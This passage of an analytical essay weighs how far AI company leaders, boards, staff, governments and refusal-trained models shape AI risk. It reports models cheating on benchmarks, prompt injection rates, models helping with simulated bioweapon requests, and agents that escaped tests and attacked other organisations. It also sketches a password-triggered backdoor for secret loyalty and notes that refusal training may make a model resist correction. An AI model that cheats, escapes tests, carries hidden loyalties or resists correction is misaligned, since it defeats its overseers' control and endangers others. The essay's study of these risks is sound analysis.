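The company matters, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. But Google's best and worst models are almost 55 percentage points apart, a wider gap than the one between OpenAI's best model and xAI's Grok, even though Hassabis led Google DeepMind throughout. Even Neon and Hydrogen, which Gray Swan dates six days apart, differ by more than a factor of two. Company leadership alone can't explain these differences. Training methods, model size and time spent fixing faults probably explain much more.

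An earlier comparison had a similar result. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, including three that OpenAI made under Altman. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found one of the three, o3, better aligned than its own models, while the other two, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, readily helped with simulated requests to design biological weapons.

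The ranking of companies also depends on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best on CheatBench, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's measure of cheating, at 11 percent. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was second at 39 percent, and Grok was at 78 percent. OpenAI, which came first in Gray Swan's test, was not in the top two, though its newest models came out later. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that malicious instructions slipped into a prompt succeeded only 2.3 and 2.5 percent of the time against two other Gemini models. Two people judging Hassabis by different tests could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

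Gray Swan, quoted by TechRadar, argues that cheating on small tasks "points to larger problems in settings where the stakes are higher." That is plausible, because training that rewards cheating could teach a model to cheat in general. But a leader has more direct control over whether to sell a model that cheats than over how often it cheats. Readers may therefore learn more about the people in charge from the decision to release Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.7 than from their cheating rates.

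### Leaders, companies and rare disasters

Bertrand and Schoar could separate the effects of managers from those of companies because the managers they studied moved between companies. None of the five AI leaders has run two frontier companies in turn, so their effects can't be separated this way. Anthropic's higher grade, for example, may come from Amodei, from the staff who joined him, or from both. If he attracted careful people who would stay after he left, he has had a large effect on the company, but replacing him now might change little.

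A company's country also affects its grade. The Future of Life Institute attributes the rating of the Chinese company Z.ai largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to the company's own leadership on safety. Anthropic and xAI are both American, so nationality can't explain the gap between them, but differences in their age, customers or safety team size could. A leader influences all of these but doesn't fully control them.

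The studies of countries and businesses have a different limitation, which is that growth and profit are measurable every year and catastrophes are not. Suppose one leader runs a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year and another runs a 2 percent risk. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is

Careful leader: 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90
Reckless leader: 0.98¹⁰ = 0.82

Both leaders would most likely retire without a catastrophe, even though one was twice as dangerous as the other. A researcher would need about 2,300 years of records for each kind of leader to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

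A chief executive who made a company grow faster by cutting tests could look excellent in the business studies while raising the risk of catastrophe. The more relevant skill is restraint when caution is expensive, and none of these studies measured it. But the studies do make it hard to believe that leaders never matter, especially where few people can overrule them. The most direct evidence about particular AI leaders comes from the few occasions when one was suddenly gone or refused to go along with a powerful customer.

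## What happened when an AI leader was removed or refused

The AI industry has had a few rough natural experiments, each of which gives some evidence about whether somebody else in a leader's place would have done much the same. Two chief executives lost their jobs and got them back within days, several founders left OpenAI to start competitors, and Amodei refused a demand from the US military.

### Altman's five days out of office

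OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, after Sutskever's memos and other complaints convinced most directors that Altman was not being honest with them. Murati became interim chief executive. Altman and Brockman, who had just lost his post as chairman, spent the weekend negotiating with the four remaining directors. Shontell (2023) reported in Fortune that the talks seemed to have failed by about 3 a.m. on Monday, New York time.

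The board then appointed another interim chief, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft announced it would hire Altman, and most of OpenAI's staff signed an open letter threatening to resign, according to the timeline in *Will Sam Altman be the CEO of OpenAI at the end of 2024?*, a question on Manifold, where people bet play money on predictions. Of roughly 770 employees, 505 had signed before the letter leaked, and the vast majority of the others signed later, according to another Manifold question. By Wednesday Altman had a deal to return.

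People on both sides of the argument about leaders cite these five days. If chief executives were interchangeable, hundreds of employees probably wouldn't have threatened to quit over the removal of one. But investors and employees defeated the directors in less than a week, even though the directors had the legal power to choose OpenAI's leader, which broadly fits the structural view. Both points show how hard Altman was to remove, but whether he was replaceable depends on what a successor would have done with the job. Neither Murati nor Shear held it long enough to make an important decision.

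The letter is also an imperfect measure of loyalty to Altman. Employees held stock that would have lost much of its value if the company had broken up, and Microsoft's offer gave them somewhere to go. Some may have signed because their colleagues did.

Murati and Shear might have run OpenAI quite differently from each other. Murati had reportedly helped to refuse the superalignment team's requests for chips, while the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), counted Shear as a big proponent of AI safety. But Shear denied that the board had removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, blamed the firing on a breakdown in communication, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. So the board was not trying to reverse a particular safety decision, and Altman's return did not restore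 one.

When Altman seemed to be on his way to Microsoft, two contributors to LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, debated whether his firing had reduced existential risk. In *Dialogue on the Claim*, one argued that it had, because the people most eager to race would follow Altman into a slow bureaucracy and get much less done. The other thought Altman was probably capable enough to overcome the bureaucracy, and that he would have more money at Microsoft and fewer cautious colleagues to restrain him. They agreed that their disagreement depended mainly on how productive the former OpenAI staff would be there. Altman returned to OpenAI, so neither prediction was tested. According to a note added 36 hours later, the optimistic model "got downweighted quickly."

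Their disagreement shows why Shear's caution might have made little difference. If nearly all the staff had left, he would have been running a careful company that no longer had much chance of being the decisive one.

### The new board and the safety staff

Altman returned under a compromise board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Only D'Angelo had served on OpenAI's board before, and he had voted to fire Altman. After an outside review of the firing, a special committee of the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, in a statement reproduced on Manifold's *Will Ilya Sutskever still lead OpenAI’s Superalignment team at the end of 2024?*. Altman later rejoined the board.

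Many of the people who worried most about powerful AI then left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024), for *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had gone by August 2024. Staff as a whole seem to have been more likely to stay. One Manifold user tried to trace the employees, about 265 of them, who had not signed the letter before it leaked and who might have been less attached to Altman. In an unfinished count, 81 percent of those the user could trace were still at OpenAI.

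The failed firing probably contributed to the loss of the safety researchers, since Sutskever lost his influence as a result. But the superalignment team had reportedly been short of chips before the firing, and some researchers might have resigned over that anyway. If the firing did drive them out, an attempt to make OpenAI more accountable left it with fewer people inclined to object.

### Attempts to measure the effect of the firing

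In December 2023, Alexander gave two readings of the episode. In the pessimistic one, which he thought much stronger, everything was back where it started, except that AI companies had turned against people who worry about AI safety. In the optimistic one, Altman might have taken control of the board and turned OpenAI into an unconstrained for-profit company if he had not been fired. On this reading, the directors would have given up their seats to prevent that, and left a new board with at least some members who cared about the public good.

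Later events have favored the pessimistic reading. Alexander himself wrote afterwards, in Astral Codex Ten, that Altman had replaced most of the board's idealists with "standard Silicon Valley business types." In February 2026, traders on a Manifold market, of whom there were only 18, gave a 26 percent chance to the theory that the directors had broadly achieved what they wanted (*Is the "Game of Thrones" theory of what happened at OpenAI broadly accurate?*).

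In September 2024, traders on a much larger Manifold market, *In a year, will we think that Sam Altman leaving OpenAI reduced AI risk?*, put the chance of a yes at 20 percent, and 526 people had taken part. The market's creator, Jonas Vollmer, planned to settle it by polling people he trusted on the subject, perhaps those at Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. The majority's choice between "reduced" and "increased" would decide the result. He said the question covered the whole chain of events that began with the board's decision, and would still stand if Altman returned to OpenAI.

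The traders' comments are more informative than the price. Some who bet on yes argued that the public fight had drawn regulators' attention and shown that a company could not be trusted to govern itself. Others thought it had made Altman more powerful and more eager to accelerate, and that companies would now avoid putting people worried about extinction on their boards. They also disagreed about what would have happened otherwise. One trader imagined a patient board that prepared its case and gave Altman a milder punishment, while another thought the board was slowly losing control and had used almost the only power it had left.

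The 20 percent figure was an estimate of how a small group would vote, so it mixed beliefs about AI risk with guesses about the voters. One trader sold a position while largely agreeing with the argument for it, because it wasn't clear whom Vollmer would ask. The voters would also have no option to say that the firing made no difference. And since the firing failed, even a perfect answer would reflect the effect of trying to remove Altman, not of having someone else in charge.

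Metaculus (2023), another forecasting site, came closer to asking about the leader. On 20 November 2023 it opened two conditional questions about whether OpenAI would announce by 30 June 2027 that it had solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. Forecasters could give one probability for the case where Altman became the next permanent chief executive and another for the case where he did not.

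The gap between two such forecasts looks like Altman's effect, but it can be large even if he has none. Suppose there are two equally likely situations. Either safety-minded people are strong inside OpenAI, and it has a 10 percent chance of making the announcement whoever leads it, or they are weak and the chance is 2 percent. Suppose also that Altman returns 20 percent of the time when they are strong and 80 percent of the time when they are weak. Then the correct forecasts are

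With Altman: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%
Without Altman: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

An announcement that the problem is solved is more than twice as likely without Altman, although by assumption he makes no difference. The gap arises because his return is only a sign that the safety-minded people are weak. To isolate his effect, forecasters would have to imagine someone choosing the chief executive by tossing a coin. Nobody will be able to check the forecast for the world without him, because that world never existed. Even in the world with him, the announcement would not prove that the problem is solved.

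### Founders who left OpenAI

OpenAI has lost several people who once seemed essential to it. Musk left its board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. Sutskever left in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, which planned to avoid commercial pressure by selling nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

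OpenAI kept growing after each departure. It replaced Musk's funding with Microsoft's, and it released ChatGPT two years after the Amodeis left. This is decent evidence that the company could replace any of them as a fundraiser or researcher. It is weaker evidence that the company could replace their caution, since nobody knows which products the Amodeis or Sutskever would have delayed if they had stayed.

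The departures had a much bigger effect on the industry. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times its level a year earlier, according to Mint's *Nvidia vs Anthropic shares* (2026). The three companies that Altman, Amodei and Musk now run all go back to the small group that created OpenAI and operate under the same national laws, yet in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded Anthropic and OpenAI far above xAI for safety. This gap fits the view that leaders matter, but the leaders' different choices of colleagues could also explain it, as could xAI being eight years younger than OpenAI.

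A person who loses one company can therefore cause or prevent harm at another, which complicates any plan to reduce risk by firing someone. In the earlier example of one reckless leader (a 50 percent chance of disaster) and four ordinary ones (10 percent each), an ordinary successor to the reckless leader cut the total risk from 67 to 41 percent. But if that leader then builds a sixth frontier company and is just as reckless there, the total is

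1 − 0.5 × 0.9⁵ = 0.70

which is slightly worse than leaving him where he was. The firing still reduces the risk on average unless he has at least an 89 percent chance of getting back to the frontier, and few founders have such good odds.

In November 2023 Altman might have been able to start a new company, with Microsoft's money and the support of nearly all of OpenAI's staff. If the staff had followed him, OpenAI would probably have dropped out of the race, leaving the same number of companies, with Altman still in charge of one. On the invented numbers, the risk would have stayed at 67 percent, and the firing would have changed little except the company's name. None of this happened. Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman start a new AI company* (2023), a question opened the day after the firing, resolved to no at the end of 2024.

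The calculation is different when careful people leave to start their own company. In the race model with identical teams, full enmity and no knowledge of anyone's strength, a sixth company raises the chance of disaster only from 80 to 83 percent, which an unusually careful newcomer could outweigh. Going from one company to two raises it from zero to 50 percent, so starting a careful company was much riskier when there were few competitors.

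### Anthropic's refusal

Altman's firing tested whether a company could do without its leader. Anthropic's leader refused a customer, the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), and the dispute tested whether the department could do without Anthropic.

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first frontier company to put its models on classified government networks. It did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's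 Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that could force it to comply. Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request, TechRadar reports.

The government carried out the first threat. On 27 February, President Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, and the company promised the same day to fight any such designation in court (Anthropic). Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered its offices to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days. The ban also covered contractors' work for the department, but not their other work. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the vast majority were unaffected.

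OpenAI, meanwhile, accepted a contract to deploy its models on military networks, according to BingX's *Anthropic CEO criticizes Pentagon's "supply chain risk" order blocking military contractors*. How much Amodei's refusal achieved depends on what OpenAI agreed to. If its contract allows the two uses he ruled out, the refusal mostly changed which company would supply the models for them. If OpenAI secured similar limits, the department gave OpenAI roughly what it had denied Anthropic, and the dispute was largely about who has final authority over how the models are used.

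A simple formula describes the general case:

Harm prevented = harm from the use × (1 − chance that a rival supplies it equally well)

If there is an 80 percent chance that a rival will step in with an equally good model, a refusal prevents a fifth of the harm on average. It may also delay the harm while the customer changes suppliers. Its influence on other companies may be the largest effect and is the hardest to predict. A successful refusal makes it easier for the next chief executive to refuse, but one that ends in punishment may make it harder.

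The courts have ruled differently on the department's two designations. On 27 August a federal court in California set one aside, because the law behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and Anthropic had been enforcing its contract in good faith. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a broader law. The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, in the law's sense, by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motives were irrelevant. Any company that trains similar limits into a model now has reason to fear the same treatment.

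The refusal cost Anthropic relatively little in direct revenue. Even if the military had paid the whole $200 million in one year, that would have been about 2 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. Amodei risked more than that, because he couldn't know how far the government would go. Still, the case doesn't show what he would do if a refusal threatened the company's survival.

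The dispute also doesn't separate Amodei's influence from Anthropic's. A successor chosen by the same board, with the same colleagues, might have set the same two limits. Two frontier companies dealing with the same customer behaved differently, which is evidence against the simplest version of the structural view, although the military's success in finding a willing supplier supports that view.

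Excluding Anthropic also left the department with one fewer supplier, which may have made it more vulnerable to hidden loyalties, though neither company intended this. Davidson thinks that having several suppliers helps protect an army against them.

### Eleven days without Huang at Nvidia

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and runs it. Nvidia isn't a frontier AI company, but nearly all frontier AI companies depend on its chips.

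Huang looked like an extreme case of key-person risk. He had 60 direct reports, and an analyst at the research firm Morningstar thought Nvidia had done little succession planning (Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia shares tumble after Jensen Huang resigns as CEO* (2026)). Before the resignation another analyst, Dan Ives, had warned that losing him could cut the company's value by 25 to 30 percent, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Sinks 8% to $159 After Jensen Huang Resigns*. The share price then moved as follows:

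| Date in 2026 | Moment | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Last close before the resignation | $173.73 |
| 20 November | Last close before the return | $125.53 |
| 23 November | Opening price after the return | $165.57 |
| 4 December | Huang back for 11 days | $138.81 |

The 28 percent fall by 20 November is close to what Ives predicted, but much of it had other causes, as investors were selling AI shares generally. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq index had fallen 17.9 percent since 6 October and Nvidia 47.5 percent, and more than half of Nvidia's loss came before Huang resigned.

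The jump on his return is cleaner evidence, because it happened within minutes of the announcement. Nvidia rose by about 33 percent that morning while the S&P 500 rose 4.1 percent, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia stock surges 33% as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* (2026). Nvidia's shares usually move about 2.3 times as much as the market, so the part that the market doesn't explain is roughly

33 − 2.3 × 4.1 = 24 percent

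Even this figure reflects other good news besides Huang's return. The government had told the board that his return posed no national security risk, and the search for a successor was over. The gain also faded quickly while Huang was in charge. About two thirds of it had gone by 4 December, after a difficult Senate hearing and a report that OpenAI's revenue was well below target (MarketBeat's *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Stock Price Down 7.8%*).

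The business barely changed while Huang was away. On 17 November Kress announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice the figure of a year earlier, and raised the growth forecast for the next financial year from 70 to 75 percent (Hindustan Times' *Nvidia interim CEO insists it's ‘business as usual’ after Jensen Huang's departure*). Nvidia's backlog of cloud orders was $2.5 trillion, up from $2 trillion three months before, according to The National's *Nvidia posts strong outlook* (2026). These results don't prove that Kress was as good as Huang, because the quarter had ended on 25 October, when he was still in charge, and customers had ordered most of the chips under him. Michael Feldman, a portfolio manager quoted by The Korea Times, thought the danger lay in coordinating Nvidia's many suppliers and customers over several years, which 11 days was too short to test.

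*Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) compares Huang's return to Altman's, and the two were alike in some respects. Both boards had the power to dismiss the leader, and both gave in after staff and investors campaigned for him. At Nvidia, a petition gathered more than 178,000 signatures, but the directors held out until President Trump joined the campaign. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said afterwards. An AI company's board may therefore find it harder to resist a government that wants a particular leader than to resist the company's staff.

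Nvidia's directors kept their seats and some of their new authority, unlike OpenAI's. Harvey Jones, who became the company's first board chair when Huang resigned, is staying on. According to Nvidia, the board also set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls, began looking for a chief compliance officer, and promised to finish its investigation.

The change most relevant to the AI race was that Nvidia stopped shipping H200 chips to China, although it had a licence to sell them, as Kress said on the earnings call (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026)). Huang had long pushed to keep access to the Chinese market, so his absence may have made the decision easier. But the Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules the day before the call, and Huang might have stopped the shipments too. If Nvidia resumed them under him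 while the rules stayed the same, that would be better evidence of his influence than any change in the share price.

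## What limits a leader's power

How much harm or good a leader can do depends on whether owners and directors, staff, governments, or AI models trained to refuse certain orders can stop him. OpenAI's board was able to dismiss Altman in 2023, though he returned within days. At Meta and SpaceX, by contrast, the leader has enough votes to defeat any attempt to remove him.

### Votes and boards

| Company | Leader | Who has the deciding votes |
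|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, with 61% |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Musk | Musk, with 85.1% before SpaceX sold shares to the public |
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Hassabis | Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with 52% |
| OpenAI | Altman | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints the directors |
| Anthropic | Amodei | An independent trust for most directors, and the seven co-founders for the rest |

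Founders usually keep control of a public company through shares with extra votes. If a founder's shares have ten votes each and everyone else's have one, a founder who owns a fraction x of the company has

Share of votes = 10x / (10x + 1 − x)

A leader whose shares carry ten votes each, when all other shares carry one, keeps a majority of the votes as long as he or she owns more than 1/11 of the company, or about 9 percent. Zuckerberg holds 61 percent of the votes at Meta while owning only about 13 percent of the company, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

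Some Meta shareholders want to phase in one vote per share over about seven years. They argue that Zuckerberg's control has enabled governance failures and large penalties, Boardroom Alpha reports. Management replies that the structure lets Meta plan for the long term and that independent directors provide enough oversight. Shareholders rejected a slate of outside proposals at the 2026 meeting, Barchart reports, and no such proposal can pass if Zuckerberg votes against it. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders who raised the subject at annual meetings but could not force a change (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*).

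Musk's position at SpaceX is even stronger. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) gives his share of the votes before the public offering. Fortune (2026) describes a letter in which investors complained that Musk controls the only class of shares that can remove him as chief executive or chairman. "As a mathematical matter," they wrote, he can be fired only if he votes against himself. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for investors, confirms that these shares also let him elect most of the board.

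Hassabis has no such protection. He has superiors at Google, and Page and Brin are above them. The two have most of Alphabet's votes while owning less than 11 percent of its shares, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Page and Brin could restrain Hassabis if he became reckless, but if they wanted him to take more risk, other shareholders could not outvote them.

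When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received about 26 percent of the for-profit company and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. A safety committee at the foundation can halt the release of a model. But nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards when the arrangement began, so they would often be supervising themselves.

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes most of the directors. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it would have to appoint directors who were willing to do it. The seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder questions, and they cast all of those votes the way a majority of them decides. Unlike Musk,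 Amodei therefore needs three other co-founders to agree with him.

That could be a substantial check. Suppose one founder wanted the block's support for something dangerous, and each of the other six independently had a 10 percent chance of agreeing. The chance that at least three would agree is only 1.6 percent. If one of the six always voted with that founder, the chance would rise to about 8 percent. It would be higher still if the founders tended to make the same mistakes, which is plausible for seven people who left OpenAI together and have stayed united since.

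The trust may also be weaker than it looks. thezvi concludes from Anthropic's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and regards it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations. The trust's strength will become clear only when it disagrees with Dario Amodei about a decision with a lot of money at stake.

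The two leaders with the firmest control, Musk and Zuckerberg, also run the two companies with the lowest safety grades of the five. The voting structure may not be the cause, since Page and Brin also firmly control Alphabet, and Google DeepMind's grade is much better. Firm control can also do good, since Zuckerberg could stop a dangerous project without persuading anyone.

### Staff who can refuse or resign

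Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist, argues that people who care about AI's future should pay less attention to chief executives and more to researchers, because skilled researchers are scarce. An AI specialist once estimated that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown, but replacing such people is slow because their training takes years. Outstanding researchers were already earning $5 million or more a year. A company that loses them may fall out of the race, so its leader has to listen to them.

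Researchers have used this power to oppose military contracts, demand protection for whistleblowers and obtain new oversight bodies. But the commentary concedes that an employee acting alone probably couldn't stop a release, that leaders control the budgets, and that others replace those who resign. In its best example of staff power, OpenAI's employees brought Altman back in 2023, which gives reason to doubt that staff will restrain a leader.

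Staff can limit a leader's power because they are hard to replace, but that may not last. Claude already writes most of the code at Anthropic, and a company that could do research with AI would have less to fear from resignations. Staff would then have the least power when the models were most dangerous, a problem that also worries people who fear an AI-enabled coup.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in early October 2026 raised the question of whether staff can safely object. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had all been outspoken. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad that he was allowed to say so. Two of the three had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*,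 2026).

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that studied the attack from outside. He says the company told him, without details and with nothing in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He believes the true reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni says the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any intellectual property. In a joint letter, the three wrote that they had coordinated with directors and senior executives when dealing with outsiders, and that Wang had told an executive after accidentally opening a sensitive email (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

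OpenAI rejects this account. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also agreed with the letter's main requests and said the company was completing contracts with outside safety assessors (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* notes that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons.

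Without the evidence from the investigation, outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company needs to protect secrets, especially if thieves could use them to copy a dangerous model. But the effect of the dismissals on other employees depends on what those employees believe happened, and the three researchers worry that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. The dismissals are weak evidence about Altman personally, because the known explanations came from other managers.

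Fear can weaken this check very quickly. Suppose ten employees notice the same danger and each independently has a 50 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 0.999

If fear cuts each person's chance to 5 percent, it becomes

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

With only two witnesses, the same fear cuts the chance of a report from 75 percent to about 10 percent. A leader who keeps a project within a very small group is therefore much less likely to be exposed, even if everyone in the group is fairly brave.

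### Governments that can switch off a model

A government can quickly override an AI company leader's decisions. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

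The government feared that people could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any such technique. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), Tom Brown, another co-founder, reportedly took over the negotiations from Amodei.

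The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to search for security risks, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*. Brown's part in the talks is slight evidence that a colleague can do some of a leader's most sensitive work, though nobody knows whether Amodei would have done worse.

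President Trump had signed an executive order on AI ten days before the shutdown. It called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, and it ruled out compulsory licensing. Just Security points out that Trump couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute authorizing it. But on 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which Altman publicly called "bad news." The government approved a broad launch less than two weeks later.

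Critics on the left and right think the companies had little real choice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the order against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the voluntary programme as a preapproval system in practice. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, thanked the companies for working with the administration and said they shared the aim of getting the best technology into use quickly and safely.

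The government had still not published the framework in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but distinguishes a process, which has published thresholds, deadlines and someone accountable for the result, from mere discretion. She points to export rules for encryption, under which the government published the key lengths that mattered but kept its assessment methods secret.

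Giving a president discretion over AI models can move the danger from a chief executive to the president. The Center for American Progress raises the possibility that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Any president with the same secret powers could do either. The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

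Much depends on whether the government can only block a model or can also use it. Suppose a chief executive and a president each independently have a 10 percent chance of wanting to do something disastrous with a model. If both must approve, the chance that it happens is

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

If either can do it alone, the chance is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

A government veto makes the world ten times safer than leaving the decision to the executive, but giving the government its own unrestricted access to the model makes the world almost twice as dangerous. The American framework has elements of both, because officials can delay a release and get the model before the public does.

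In the European Union, an AI company's leader shares power with regulators. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, examine models and require companies to reduce risks, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web.

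The law caps the fine at 3% of turnover in the previous financial year, so the maximum changes a lot from year to year for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Its 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, which limits a fine in 2026 to about $140 million. Three percent of its annualised revenue of $81 billion would be about $2.4 billion. A $140 million fine would be tiny for a company of Anthropic's size, and the power to close the European market is a much greater threat.

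The Commission has barely begun to use these powers. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings as early as December, though a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Some lawyers think the law does not cover models that are still in testing. A Commission official told journalists that the law would apply once a model escaped and affected the European market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). If the official is right, the Commission has little power to prevent an escape, though it can punish one afterwards.

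Staffing also limits the EU AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. The Commission may also hesitate to punish American companies while Trump accuses it of targeting them.

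### Models trained to refuse

A leader who wanted to seize power with AI would need the AI to cooperate. Soldiers and officials have stopped coups in the past by refusing to take part. Companies can train their models to refuse too, which would partly replace that check.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document published in January 2026 that sets out how the company wants the model to behave, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Its criteria for legitimacy are whether people are gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. In 2025 OpenAI added a related principle to its equivalent document, the Model Spec, ruling out the use of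 its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

These rules are useful against outsiders and ordinary employees but much weaker against the head of the company, who can order staff to train a version of the model without them. Anthropic's constitution covers its general public models, and the company also has specialised models that don't fully fit it. Clever prompts may also defeat the rules. Anthropic wrote in its June statement that probably no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

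Outsiders would also struggle to confirm that a model follows the published rules. Suppose someone trained a model to obey one person whenever a prompt contained a secret password of eight random letters. There are

26⁸ ≈ 209 billion

possible passwords, so a tester who tried a million of them would have about one chance in 209,000 of finding the right one. In every other test the model would seem loyal to the published rules. Inspectors would have to examine how the company trained the model, and then confirm that the copy in use was the one they had examined. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of this if they had full access to training records.

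Even if the rules work, a model that refuses whatever it considers illegitimate might wrongly refuse a lawful order or resist people trying to correct it, which would increase the risk of losing control of it. Anthropic tries to avoid this by asking Claude to refuse openly, as a conscientious objector would, without deceiving or sabotaging the people who oversee it. But a leader can still retrain a model that refuses to help in this way.

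### Replacing the leader, sharing power or changing the rules

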